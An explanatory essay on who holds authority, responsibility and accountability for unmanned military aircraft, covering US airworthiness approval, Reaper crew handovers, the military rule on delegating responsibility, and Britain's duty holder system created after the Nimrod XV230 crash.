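# Authority and responsibility for unmanned military aircraft: who answers for airworthiness and for missions

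## Who decides what on an unmanned military flight

An unmanned military aircraft is one that carries no human operator. A crew may fly it by radio from a control station on the ground, or it may follow a route loaded beforehand. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) gives the US military's definition, which covers flight "with or without human remote control". The smallest fit in a soldier's pack, and the largest have the wingspan of an airliner. Armed forces use them mostly for surveillance, and some to attack.

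Separate chains of people usually decide whether an unmanned military aircraft is airworthy and how it is used on a mission. The airworthiness decision is whether the aircraft, in its design and present condition, is fit to fly without unacceptable danger to people. Mission decisions cover where it goes, what it watches and whether it fires.

People use "responsible" to mean several different things, which on a military flight often fall to different people. Authority is the recognised power to make a decision or give an order, and its holder can delegate it within limits. Responsibility is the duty, attached to a post, to make sure that people do something properly. Under military doctrine, a commander may delegate authority but not responsibility. Accountability is the obligation to explain one's decisions to a named superior, regulator or court and to bear the consequences. Liability is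 exposure to a legal penalty or a claim for compensation. Blame is a judgement that a person did wrong and that harm resulted.

Two crews in different places normally fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone of the US Air Force. A launch and recovery crew at an airfield near the area of operations handles take-off and landing, and a mission crew, often in the United States, flies the aircraft by satellite link in between. For example, *Air Force reactivates Reaper drone squadron at Nevada base* (Nieberg, March 2026) reported that the service had brought back a squadron at Creech Air Force Base to fly Reapers on missions overseas.

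### Before take-off

The first decision about a sortie, whether the aircraft may fly at all, comes long before it. Under the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), each military department names an airworthiness authority, an official of general's rank or the civilian equivalent, who has engineers assess the design and must approve it before anyone flies it. The engineers assess the whole "air system", which includes the control station, communications and weapons as well as the aircraft. They also specify the configuration and operating limits that the approval covers. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2025) assigns the Air Force role to the commander of Air Force Materiel Command, who designates a technical airworthiness authority to lead the engineers. This technical authority can issue approvals on the commander's behalf.

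A U.S. Air Force airworthiness bulletin separates approval of the design from certification of each aircraft, because a sound design does not guarantee that every aircraft is sound. The programme manager, the official who runs the type's purchase and upkeep, issues a certificate to each aircraft that matches the approved configuration and is in a condition for safe flight.

Some danger always remains, and somebody has to accept it. Another U.S. Air Force bulletin requires programmes, before the approval is issued, either to resolve each hazard that arises from a departure from the design criteria or to have a "risk acceptance authority" accept the remaining risk. Engineers can estimate how likely a failure is and how many people it might hurt, but the rules leave the decision to accept that risk to an official who is named on the acceptance.

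Commanders of the U.S. Air Force's major commands may use only air systems with a valid approval, and only with qualified crews. Within those limits, the flying unit's own commanders authorise the sortie and set its local conditions. Under the Air Force's *MQ-9—Operations Procedures* (2023), for example, an operations group commander can permit flight within 25 nautical miles of a thunderstorm when the mission needs it, and a crew member who missed the briefing needs the operations supervisor's approval to take part.

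The Department of the Air Force allows one exception to this arrangement. When engineers cannot assess or approve an aircraft in time, military commanders have "the prerogative to conduct missions while employing prudent risk mitigation measures". The person who wants the mission flown may then also decide whether the aircraft is safe enough to fly it.

The pilots make the last check before take-off. The launch pilot reads the maintenance forms and reports any open faults to the mission pilot. Neither may accept an aircraft with a malfunction that the flight manual treats as an emergency until maintainers have dealt with it. If a fault is less serious, the launch crew may take off only if the mission crew, possibly several thousand miles away, confirms that it will not harm the mission.

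### From take-off to landing

Every flight has a pilot in command, who has final authority over its safe conduct. The U.S. Air Force requires the crew to decide who that is before it takes control of the aircraft, and nobody starts the engine without that pilot's order. The pilot in command changes during the sortie. The launch crew hands the aircraft to the mission crew after take-off, and on a long flight one mission pilot relieves another. The crew changes one seat at a time so that someone is always watching the aircraft.

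During the handover, authority to do the checks can be separate from responsibility for them. A squadron commander may authorise someone outside the receiving crew to set up the control station and run through its checklists. The pilot who then takes the aircraft is still responsible for every item needed to gain control of it, including those already reported as complete.

Before releasing a weapon, the mission crew must positively identify the target and comply with the theatre's rules of engagement. Whoever holds strike authority under those rules must also approve the strike, and that person may be outside the control station. The pilot operates the master arm switch and the trigger, while the sensor operator, the second member of the crew, operates any laser that guides the weapon.

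If the radio link fails, nobody on the ground can steer the aircraft. The pilot therefore decides in advance where it will go, by loading an "emergency mission", a route that the aircraft flies on its own. The Air Force requires pilots to keep that route clear of bad weather, threats, high ground and restricted airspace as the sortie progresses, and crews check its status at least once an hour. On the way home, the pilot deletes each waypoint as the aircraft passes it, until the whole route lies within direct radio range of the launch station, typically about 70 nautical miles.

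This does not always save the aircraft. About 16 hours into the flight of an MQ-1 Predator, the Reaper's smaller predecessor, a new crew lost both video and command link within a minute of sitting down. The U.S. Air Force investigated the loss, but nobody knows where the aircraft came down. In another Predator loss, which the Air Force put at about $4.2 million, the pilot's controls locked up just as the link failed. The investigators traced the lock-up to a software anomaly that a particular sequence of display selections can trigger. The pilot in command was responsible for that aircraft, but blame for the frozen controls is much harder to place because the crew made the selections, someone else wrote the software, and someone else again tested it.

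If all goes well, the launch and recovery crew takes back control of the MQ-9 Reaper and lands it. In one case that Air & Space Forces Magazine described, a Reaper's starter generator failed in flight, and the mission crew diverted the aircraft to an alternate recovery crew. That crew tried to take control with equipment they had not calibrated for an MQ-9. The aircraft went into reverse thrust and stalled, and its flight control assemblies failed. The mission crew regained control but could no longer land the aircraft. Responsibility had returned to the mission crew, but most of the blame seems to lie with the alternate recovery crew.

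After a crash, the U.S. Air Force investigates the cause separately from any question of legal liability. The *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation* into a Predator that crashed on 2 February 2016 opens with a notice that, under federal law, no court may treat the investigator's opinion on the cause as evidence in a civil or criminal case arising from the accident, or as an admission of liability. An investigator can therefore write frankly that a pilot's mistake caused the crash, but anyone who wants to sue or prosecute has to prove it with other evidence.

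An officer can be accountable for aircraft that someone else approved. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Update to Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Policy* (2025) provides the clearest example, though it covers much smaller aircraft. Colonels may now grant certain small drones authority to operate, but generals must report every small drone that units under their command use, whoever approved it. If a colonel approves a drone whose parts break the statutory limits on foreign components, the colonel, rather than the general, may have to answer for the violation of law.

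### Why two chains of people

The obvious reason to separate airworthiness decisions from mission decisions is that a commander who needs images urgently, or a programme office that is behind schedule, has a motive to judge the aircraft favourably. The U.S. Department of Defense therefore wants the airworthiness organisation to be "sufficiently independent of any acquisition program and operational influence" to judge objectively. The two decisions also require different knowledge, since engineers assess a design once, for a whole fleet and its intended use, while a commander weighs one flight against what it might achieve.

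Other countries divide authority differently. Britain names duty holders, officers who answer personally for the risk to life from the aircraft in their charge. Canada has three authorities, for operational airworthiness, technical airworthiness and investigation. According to the Canadian Department of National Defence's *Airworthiness Authority overview*, a senior Airworthiness Authority is responsible for preventing interference with any of them. That senior authority is also the head of the air force, however, so the separation does not extend to the top of the service. In the US Air Force, too, the general who approves designs belongs to the service that wants to fly them. Independence within an organisation probably protects better against pressure from a squadron or programme office than from a chief of staff.

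Some decisions concern both airworthiness and the mission. One is whether to launch with a known fault, which is presumably why both crews have a say in it. Another is the lost-link route, which is part of the mission plan but also determines which buildings the aircraft will fly over when nobody can control it.

### What changes when nobody is aboard

Much of airworthiness on a manned aircraft is about keeping the crew alive. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges that this risk may drop out of the assessment when there is no crew on board, but officials must still identify and accept the risks to people on the ground, property and the environment. People in other aircraft are also at risk. Pilots avoid collisions partly by looking out of the window, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil regulator, notes in *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)* that a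 large drone with no pilot on board cannot do this and needs another way to keep clear. The FAA does not certify military aircraft for this, because military operators determine the airworthiness of their own aircraft and the qualifications of their own pilots.

Where the aircraft flies therefore matters a great deal, because an engine failure that would be tolerable over an empty range might kill people over a town. The simplest precaution is to keep drones away from everyone else, and Britain did this with the Protector, its version of a newer relative of the Reaper. The Ministry of Defence told Janes (2023) that the Protector could fly only in segregated airspace until it had its certificate. The Military Aviation Authority, the British military regulator, issued a type certificate on 29 April 2025. The manufacturer, General Atomics, announced in *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its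 Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025) that the aircraft may now operate without geographic restrictions, "including over populous areas". The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) also interpreted the certificate as ending the restriction to reserved airspace.

### Classes of aircraft by size and by risk

A Protector and a hand-launched drone need different levels of scrutiny. The US military sorts its unmanned aircraft into five groups by maximum take-off weight, usual operating height and speed. It adopted this scheme in 2008. Earlier, it had sorted them by mission into classes such as close-range and medium-range.

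| Group | Weight at take-off | Usual operating height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20 lb (9 kg) | Below 1,200 ft above the ground |
| 2 | 21 to 55 lb (25 kg) | Below 3,500 ft above the ground |
| 3 | Over 55 lb, up to 1,320 lb (599 kg) | Below 18,000 ft above sea level |
| 4 | Over 1,320 lb | Usually below 18,000 ft above sea level |
| 5 | Over 1,320 lb | Typically well above 18,000 ft |

The 55 lb line matches the FAA's limit for a small drone. The Congressional Research Service attributes this match partly to a wish to fit military drones into civil airspace. NATO uses three classes rather than the American groups. The American groups also help determine who decides. In the U.S. Marine Corps, one headquarters office governs Groups 1 and 2, and the aviation office governs Groups 3 to 5. *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, issued by the Department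 of War (as the Department of Defense now calls itself), places programmes in Groups 1 to 3 under a single manager, except for major acquisitions.

Weight is a reasonable first guess at how much harm a falling aircraft can do, but a 50 lb drone above a crowd may endanger more people than a 1,000 lb one above open sea. Classifying aircraft by risk means assessing what they could hit, how likely that is and what would follow. The FAA takes this approach with some large civil drones, using the risk of the proposed operation to decide whether an aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Critics also object that the size groups don't account for how much of the flying is automated.

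### Remote control, automation and autonomy

Under remote control, a person steers the aircraft from somewhere else. For example, a Reaper pilot landing by hand from a ground station chooses each movement of the controls.

Automation is a machine doing a task that a person once did. Reapers can now take off and land automatically, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* described a training wing flying an entire mission by satellite, including landings. The crew still supervises, and on any approach, automatic or manual, the sensor operator watches the descent and calls for the aircraft to climb away if, for example, it is sinking at a steady rate of more than 800 feet a minute below 50 feet. The lost-link route is also automation, because the aircraft follows waypoints that a pilot chose.

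An autonomous machine chooses among actions, within set bounds, without a person approving each one. One-way attack drones carry a built-in warhead and dive onto their target. The Congressional Research Service notes that some can wait while an operator selects among possible targets, and others attack a target that someone programmed before launch. In both cases a person picks the target. A drone that circled an area and chose on its own which of several radars to strike would be autonomous, because a person would have set its bounds but not picked the radar.

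American policy already handles permission for autonomy separately. A Pentagon memorandum of July 2025 gave colonels wide new powers over small drones. But they may test autonomous ones only if the drones are non-lethal, and only in controlled environments and in coordination with the installation commander, as The War Zone reported in *Pentagon Just Made A Massive, Long Overdue Shift To Arm Its Troops*.

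## The rule that authority can be delegated but responsibility cannot

The rule that commanders may delegate authority but not responsibility is much older than unmanned aircraft, and the regulations behind it are worded more carefully than the slogan.

### How the regulations word it

The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (Army Regulation 600-20, 2025) makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". It also has them assign "portions of both" authority and responsibility to subordinate commanders and staff. Commanders may then hold those people responsible for their actions, but they keep "overall responsibility" themselves. The general in charge of an Army base may even delegate "duties and responsibilities" to certain other officers, as long as the delegation is in writing and has an end date.

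Taken literally, the slogan is wrong about the US Army. Army commanders can delegate responsibility, but they remain responsible themselves when they do.

The Army has used stronger wording. Its 2003 manual on command, FM 6-0, called commanders "solely responsible" for what subordinates do with delegated authority. Taken literally, this would leave the subordinates with no responsibility at all. That would be strange, because the manual preferred "mission command", as *The Officer at Work* (Swain and Pierce, 2017) points out. In this style of command, superiors set the aim and subordinates work out how to achieve it. An army can hardly ask people for initiative without giving them responsibility for how they use it. Perhaps the wording only meant that a higher headquarters should look only to the commander, not to subordinates, for an explanation.

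The US Navy's rule on responsibility is stricter than the Army's. *The Commanding Officer*, a chapter of US Navy Regulations, makes a captain's responsibility for the command "absolute" unless a competent authority relieves the captain of it or the regulations provide otherwise. The same rule appears in the Code of Federal Regulations. Captains may delegate authority "for the execution of details", but they keep responsibility for the safety, well-being and efficiency of the whole command. The Navy also promises them authority "commensurate" with that responsibility.

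The Navy applies the chapter, "where pertinent", to aircraft commanders and to whoever is standing the command duty. That wording does not require an aircraft commander to be on board.

### Where the rule came from

The strict version of this rule comes from navies. Swain and Pierce explain that warships often operated alone, far from help, where one mistake could kill everybody on board. Nobody could supervise a captain from shore, so navies gave captains great freedom and punished them severely when things went wrong. Generals have had less independence because their superiors can visit and look around.

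By the Second World War, the US Navy had a version of the rule that covered every level of command. *Command and Operations*, a chapter of the service's wartime instructions, states, "No delegation of authority can relieve the senior of his inherent responsibility."

Writers on business management were developing similar ideas. Henri Fayol, a French mining engineer who ran a large company, argued that responsibility follows naturally from authority and arises wherever somebody exercises it. Lyndall Urwick, a British army officer who became a management consultant, held that a superior's responsibility for the acts of subordinates is "absolute", according to The Business Professor's *Urwick's 10 Principles of Organization*. James Mooney, an executive at General Motors, wrote that delegation involves "a dual responsibility", as quoted in Quotewise's *James D. Mooney*.

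Some of this probably came from the armed forces. Jones (1914) looked for principles of factory administration in war, statecraft and science, on the grounds that successful businessmen usually hid their methods. Urwick could draw on his own military service. Urwick and the Navy both used the word "absolute", but that is weak evidence of who borrowed from whom. Some management writers disliked the whole vocabulary. Mary Parker Follett thought phrases such as "delegation of authority" were left over from former days and misdescribed how many plants worked.

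The most quoted version is by Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme for 34 years. *Caught in the Leadership Paradox* (Cantonwine, 2014) dates it to testimony he gave to Congress in 1961. Rickover said of responsibility that "You may share it with others, but your portion is not diminished", and that a person who delegates it still has it. A commander can therefore delegate responsibility and still keep it under Rickover's version, as under the Army's regulation but not under the slogan.

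### Four things the rule might mean

The phrase "remains responsible" could mean that a commander must still make sure people do the job properly, must explain the outcome to a superior, deserves the blame if it goes badly, or can face a legal penalty. The texts support some of these readings better than others.

The Navy's wartime instructions best support the duty that a commander keeps after delegating. Under these instructions, a commander who splits a task among subordinates still has to see that they complete their parts and that the parts together accomplish the whole. Two subordinates may each do exactly what the commander told them to and still leave a gap between them that only the commander is in a position to notice.

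The requirement to explain also has good support, though more of it comes from what the services do than from the wording of the rule. Swain and Pierce note that the Navy often removes captains and gives no reason beyond "loss of confidence". A captain can therefore lose command without proof of wrongdoing.

It is more doubtful that a commander is always to blame. Captain Larry Seaquist, who had commanded the battleship *Iowa*, wrote about the rule in 1991, after an explosion on the ship killed everyone manning one of its main gun turrets. He described accountability as a severe standard that covers everything under a commander. The one traditional exception was an "act of God" that no prudent commander could reasonably have foreseen. Commanders also had to be "forehanded", which meant thinking through and preparing for even unlikely emergencies. If blame depends on what a commander could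 have foreseen, the rule is a very demanding standard of care, and calling it "absolute" is an exaggeration.

The *Wall Street Journal* took a harder line in 1952, after the USS *Hobson* collided with an aircraft carrier and sank, killing 176 sailors. Its editorial called it cruel to hold "good and well-intentioned men" accountable, but defended the practice. It argued that such officers should bear the consequences whether or not they were bad officers, so it does not support the blame reading either.

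The rule has the least support when responsibility means legal liability. In 1994, US Air Force aircraft shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Swain and Pierce report that no criminal convictions followed. General Ronald Fogleman, the head of the Air Force, then reviewed how the people involved had otherwise been treated and found performance evaluations that did not reflect how serious the incident was. He added new evaluations and barred the responsible officers from flying for at least three years. He said Air Force standards "require far more than mere compliance with the law". The Army's regulation covers commanders' responsibility under the law of war in a separate paragraph, and under that doctrine a superior is criminally liable only for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

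The rule is best understood as a claim about duty and accountability. Whether the commander also deserves blame or punishment depends on what he or she did.

### The argument for the rule

The usual case for the rule runs roughly as follows:

1. If commanders could shed responsibility by delegating, they would delegate their riskiest decisions in order to escape the consequences.
2. People supervise properly only when they will have to answer for the result.
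3. Subordinates need one person to answer to.

C: Therefore, the commander who delegates a decision should remain responsible for it.

The argument that the rule stops commanders from escaping blame is convincing. Commanders choose what to delegate and to whom, so if responsibility passed to the delegate with the task, they could always find a junior officer to take the blame. But this only shows that commanders should answer for what they still control, such as the choice of delegate, the limits they set, the resources they provide and the checks they make. It doesn't show that they should answer for every mistake by a competent person whom they chose and briefed well.

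The rule may also discourage delegation, because commanders who will answer for every decision have a motive to make those decisions themselves. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, Admiral Ernest King sent his commanders two memoranda on the subject because he feared that detailed orders from above were sapping subordinates' initiative. About thirty years later, Admiral Arleigh Burke complained that over-supervision was undermining local authority. After Vietnam, the Army and Marine Corps tried to get rid of what critics called a "zero defects" mentality. Swain and Pierce, who recount these examples, expect the balance between central responsibility and local decisions to need continual adjustment. The rule is probably not the only cause of over-supervision, since better communications also make it easier for commanders to interfere.

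Accountability probably makes people supervise more carefully. Rickover, who felt personally responsible for every part of his organisation, required people throughout it to write weekly letters about the problems in their areas. He read the pink carbon copies, called "the pinks", and on Monday took up anything serious with whoever was responsible. This way he could find out about a problem even if several layers of managers didn't want him to know.

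However, making officers responsible for their subordinates gives them a reason to supervise but not the means. Rickover had a reporting system of his own design and decades to make it work. Urwick, who thought superiors absolutely responsible for their subordinates, also thought that nobody should directly supervise more than five or six people whose work interlocks. The two principles belong together, because an officer with forty subordinates and no time to check on them will not supervise them much, even if held responsible for all forty.

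The *Hobson* editorial made the related claim that crews will not long trust leaders who feel they are beyond accountability. This is plausible but hard to test, because ships differ from other military settings in many ways besides the Navy's strictness.

The idea that subordinates need one person to answer to is the weakest part of the argument. The political scientist Herbert Simon attacked it in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), along with other textbook principles of management. He compared them to proverbs because almost every one is contradicted by another that is equally plausible. For example, managers learn to arrange staff in a "determinate hierarchy of authority" and also to have them specialise. These principles conflict because a specialist is not much use unless people outside the specialist's own chain of command have to listen.

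The US Army does not follow the principle strictly either. A garrison commander, who runs the services on a base, receives separate performance ratings from a director in the Army's installation management organisation and the general in charge of the base. Even the Navy's wartime instructions limited each commander to one immediate superior only "for the performance of the same duty", which allows a second superior for a different duty. An unmanned aircraft's crew has two superiors when it answers to one chain for staying within the aircraft's approved limits and to another for the mission. Anyone with two superiors needs to know who answers for which decision, and whose order prevails if two conflict.

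### Objections

Many people find it unfair to blame someone for what they could not control. Defenders of the rule largely accept this principle, even though no captain controls everything the crew does. Swain and Pierce hold that responsibility requires the power and ability to do what is expected, and Urwick wanted authority and responsibility to correspond in every position.

The best reply is that a duty to supervise, and to explain what happened, is not unfair in the way that undeserved blame is. Dismissal is harder to defend. The Navy can describe it as a withdrawal of trust, but to a captain whose career has just ended it must feel like a punishment. The *Hobson* editorial argued that the only alternative is "an end to responsibility". That seems too strong, because a navy could make every captain explain every accident and still punish only those who should have foreseen one.

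The rule could also excuse everyone below the commander. In a passage from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon* that Swain and Pierce quote, the officer on watch in a violent storm feels great relief just because his captain has come on deck. The relief is natural, but an officer who feels it may stop thinking for himself. Making the commander "solely" responsible would increase that risk. The U.S. Army's current regulation avoids the problem by letting commanders hold subordinates responsible as well, and the Navy's wartime commanders were to hold their subordinates "immediately responsible" for their tasks. Their superiors' responsibility did not excuse the officers whom Fogleman barred from flying.

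Rickover's point that responsibility can be shared without shrinking is sometimes used against the rule, but it only counts against the slogan. If two mechanics must each check a valve, each has the whole duty, unlike compensation, where one party can pay less if another pays more. The practical danger is that each mechanic assumes the other has looked. Rickover wanted to guard against this by always being able to "point your finger at the man who is responsible", which is easier if every duty is assigned to a named person from the start.

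The one real exception is a formal change of command. A US Navy captain leaving a ship hands over unexecuted orders and the keys to the magazines, and signs the logs. A report of the transfer lists anything unsatisfactory about the ship. The new captain is then responsible for the ship, though the old captain presumably still answers for earlier decisions and for any defects he or she concealed.

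Captains cannot relieve themselves, because only a "competent authority" above them can do so. Transferring control over a force also does not always transfer command. For example, with the approval of the President or the Secretary of Defense, a foreign officer may exercise operational control over US Army units but may not command American soldiers.

Commanders who delegate can still supervise the work and take the decision back, which they cannot do once they have handed over their post. On a Reaper sortie, the launch pilot hands over the aircraft, while a squadron commander who authorises someone to run the checklists has only delegated a task.

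### A sleeping captain and a disobedient pilot

Suppose a ship runs aground at three in the morning while its captain is asleep. The captain had to sleep sometime, and had left a qualified officer in charge of the watch. Under the Navy's rule, the captain was responsible for the ship the whole time.

A ship's captain can have a duty to keep the ship off the rocks even while asleep, because the captain can carry out most of that duty before going to bed by choosing and training the watch officer, checking the planned route and leaving clear orders about when to be woken. A drone pilot who chooses a lost-link route is in a similar position.

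The captain must therefore explain the grounding, and may well lose command of the ship. The captain's share of the blame depends on his preparations. If the watch officer was well trained, had orders to call the captain when the ship left its track, and failed to call, most of the blame is the watch officer's. If the captain had shouted at the last person who woke him, much of the blame is his. If the ship hit an uncharted rock, the captain probably deserves no blame by Seaquist's standard. The watch officer cannot argue that the captain was in charge, because the same chapter of Navy regulations also applies to those standing the command duty.

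Suppose a squadron commander forbids crews to fly their drones below a certain height. One pilot does so anyway to get better pictures, and the drone hits a house. The commander is still responsible, in the sense of having a duty, because "everything their command does" includes what it does against orders. The commander must find out what happened, deal with the pilot, prevent a repetition and report to the next level up.

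The squadron commander's blame depends mostly on what he or she knew. If the order was clear and the pilot had a good record, the commander could have done little more. If the pilot had done the same thing twice before and come back with excellent pictures, and nobody had objected, the pilot had little reason to take the order seriously. Burke thought a commander's most important responsibility was to set high standards, reward those who did extraordinarily well and punish those who failed.

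This kind of disobedience is different from initiative. The Navy's wartime instructions allowed a subordinate to depart from an order if the superior had evidently given it without knowing the situation and obeying it rigidly would not further the superior's plan. The subordinate had to ask for new orders if there was time, and otherwise choose the task the superior would have assigned if he had known all the facts. The pilot in the example knew why the order existed and had plenty of time to ask.

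### What the rule assumes about the delegate

It is reasonable to hold commanders responsible for other people's decisions only if, among other things, those people understand what the commander is trying to achieve. The Navy's wartime instructions aimed at such close mutual understanding that each subordinate, without specific instructions, "acts instinctively as his immediate superior would have him act". A delegate who understood only the literal words of an order would keep following it after it had stopped making sense.

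The delegate must also be able to object. Swain and Pierce describe a Second World War plan to drop the 82nd Airborne Division on Rome. Its commander, General Matthew Ridgway, thought the plan would waste his soldiers' lives and took his objections up to the Allied theatre commander, whose chief of staff helped him get agreement to send a two-man team to meet the Italian government first. The team radioed back that conditions were bad, and the Allies cancelled the drop when the soldiers and planes were already on the runway.

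Ridgway argued against the attack but did not refuse to lead it, and he was ready to go ahead if his superiors insisted. Under military discipline, officers are generally expected to refuse unlawful orders but only to argue against foolish ones. Even so, his superiors avoided a probable disaster because the person they had given the task to could recognise a bad plan and tell them so.

The delegate then has to report back, because otherwise the superior would go on supervising a plan that was no longer being followed. The Department of the Navy (2014) lets commanding officers depart from their orders "upon his or her own responsibility", but requires them to report the circumstances immediately to whoever gave the orders. The wartime instructions also required subordinates to inform everyone else the change affected.

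Finally, the delegate must have something to lose. A subordinate deciding whether to follow a commander's limits knows that the commander can give a bad evaluation, take away a post or bring charges. Most officers behave well for better reasons, but the prospect of punishment helps commanders restrain subordinates they cannot see, and it has no effect on a machine.

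## The named person who answers for airworthiness

Britain's duty holders answer for the risk to life from military aircraft, both manned and unmanned. Britain created the role after the loss of Nimrod XV230, a manned Royal Air Force (RAF) reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, the Nimrod caught fire over southern Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first fire warning, a Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died.

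The Defence Secretary appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to find out how the Ministry of Defence had come to think the aircraft safe. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), became the basis of the present British system. Haddon-Cave later told an oil industry conference that the accident had been waiting to happen for decades (*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, 2013). Designers had put hot pipes where leaking fuel could touch them, and nobody had been alarmed by a history of leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

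### How the ministry diluted responsibility

The Nimrod safety case was the ministry's best chance to find the danger. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an aircraft is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. BAE Systems prepared this one, with the technology firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes the review's finding that the work took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and missed the key dangers. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

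Haddon-Cave's chapter on the ministry, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, explains why nobody caught the mistake. From 2000, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in about five years. During a series of reorganisations, the ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF and stopped full airworthiness audits. It also removed a tier of two-star officers, equivalent to major generals, from the chain of letters that delegated airworthiness authority. Group Captain George Baber, who led the Nimrod project team, told the review that he felt "abandoned" when that tier above him disappeared.

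In 1998, an RAF review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to keep up its old level of activity with far fewer people. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting about the report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave found that by the time of the accident, it was hard to work out who was responsible or accountable for what. Many people had some duty to check the safety case, and each seems to have relied on someone else, as two mechanics might if both had to check the same valve.

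### Whom the review blamed

Haddon-Cave named ten people, and The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* gives his reasons for each. Five came from the Ministry of Defence, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. The most senior were General Sir Sam Cowan and Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger. Cowan had announced the 20 per cent target without thinking enough about its effect on safety, and Pledger inherited the target and did not question it. Haddon-Cave accused Baber of a "fundamental failure of leadership" over the safety case. One of the QinetiQ managers had approved BAE Systems reports, or let others approve them, without reading them.

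Haddon-Cave closely followed the rule about delegation when he judged Wing Commander Michael Eagles. Eagles was supposed to manage production of the safety case, but delegated it "wholesale" to a civilian, Frank Walsh, who did not have the experience to run it. Eagles could give Walsh the work but still had to make sure that Walsh did it properly, and Haddon-Cave blamed him for not doing so. He also blamed Walsh, mainly for covering over mistakes instead of admitting them, and did not accept either man's faults as an excuse for the other's.

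SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* contrasts Haddon-Cave's naming of individuals with the practice of civil accident investigators, who work under international rules and avoid naming people in this way. It quotes his test, which was to name people only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", and only if their conduct fell well below what their rank and role required.

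A campaign website's page *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings* objects that the people Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply, and that he disregarded evidence of systemic failings from the mid-1980s onwards. It says he dated the failings from 1998, blamed the officers who served after that date and praised their predecessors. Another page on the site, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, quotes his terms of reference, which covered the whole period from the Nimrod MR2's introduction in 1979.

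The complaint about dates is partly right. Haddon-Cave went back to the 1960s for the aircraft's design, but his account of the ministry's decline concentrates on 1998 to 2006. If the airworthiness system was already failing in 1990, Cowan and Pledger inherited some of the problem. They would then deserve less of the blame, but still some, because they would have cut the budget of a system already in trouble.

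The complaint about a right of reply is harder to judge. Baber gave the review an interview, so he could put his side before publication, but that is not the same as answering a specific accusation. Pennington also points out that the review was not a public inquiry with statutory powers, though he thought the naming proved its independence. Publication had consequences for Baber without any trial. About a week later, a ministry spokesman told The Independent that he no longer had any job connected with airworthiness or safety.

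A deeper objection is that Haddon-Cave blamed people for failures he also traced to their circumstances. He wrote that the cuts and reorganisations went some way towards explaining what Baber and Eagles did, but did not excuse it. This position is consistent, because an overworked officer can still decide which task to neglect, and Haddon-Cave thought these two had neglected the wrong one. Still, it is uncomfortable that Baber answered by name for unsupervised work after the ministry had taken away his supervisors.

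### Three levels of duty holder

Haddon-Cave wanted clearly identified duty holders in the front-line commands, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, a summary by the safety consultancy Aerossurance. The government agreed. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations and the creation of an independent military regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority.

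The main rule is Regulatory Article 1020, the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1020*, whose thirteenth issue dates from November 2024. It provides for duty holders at three levels in each service:

| Level | Who usually holds it | What the holder answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | The head of the service | That the service has a working safety system, with the money and trained people it needs |
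| Operating | A two-star officer with a flying background | Safe operation, upkeep and the safety case for each type in his or her charge |
| Delivery | An officer of group captain's rank, often the station commander | Safe operation and upkeep of the aircraft at one or more units |

Service chiefs become duty holders automatically with their post. They appoint the other duty holders by name, and each appointee must formally accept. The regulator has to endorse the appointments, based on evidence that each appointee is qualified, and it treats experience of supervising flying as essential. For certain kinds of drone, it may agree to a delivery duty holder of lower rank.

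Naming people is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to the Nimrod. An air vice-marshal who is responsible for a safety case knows that investigators will come to her first.

Duty holders have to show that the risk to life is both "as low as reasonably practicable" and "tolerable", and a risk can pass one test and fail the other. In English law, a risk is as low as reasonably practicable when the cost and trouble of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule goes back to a 1949 case about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's civilian safety regulator, has suggested an upper limit for tolerable risk of a 1 in 1,000 chance of death a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public.

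For example, a drone might have a one in a million chance each year of dropping a camera on someone. That is well under the ceiling, but if a £20 strap would hold the camera, the risk is not as low as reasonably practicable, and the duty holder should buy the strap. Another drone might have only one engine and no room for a second. Nobody could reasonably do more about the engine, but if the drone circled one small village all year, the risk to the villagers might still be intolerable.

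A duty holder who identifies a risk that does not demonstrably pass both tests should stop routine flying. The word "routine" leaves room for a commander on operations to continue.

### A safety chain beside the chain of command

Duty holders answer to the Defence Secretary for air safety through the duty holders above them. The ordinary chain of command still directs what the aircraft do, but it may not direct or try to influence a duty holder's safety decisions. The Military Aviation Authority hopes this will produce "beneficial tension" between safety and delivery.

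However, the two chains often contain the same people. A station commander who is also a delivery duty holder answers to one superior who wants more sorties and another who wants less risk. As in Canada, the chains meet at the top, where the head of the service is also the senior duty holder. The rule against influence probably works well against an explicit order to accept a risk, but it can do much less to stop an ambitious officer from telling superiors what they want to hear.

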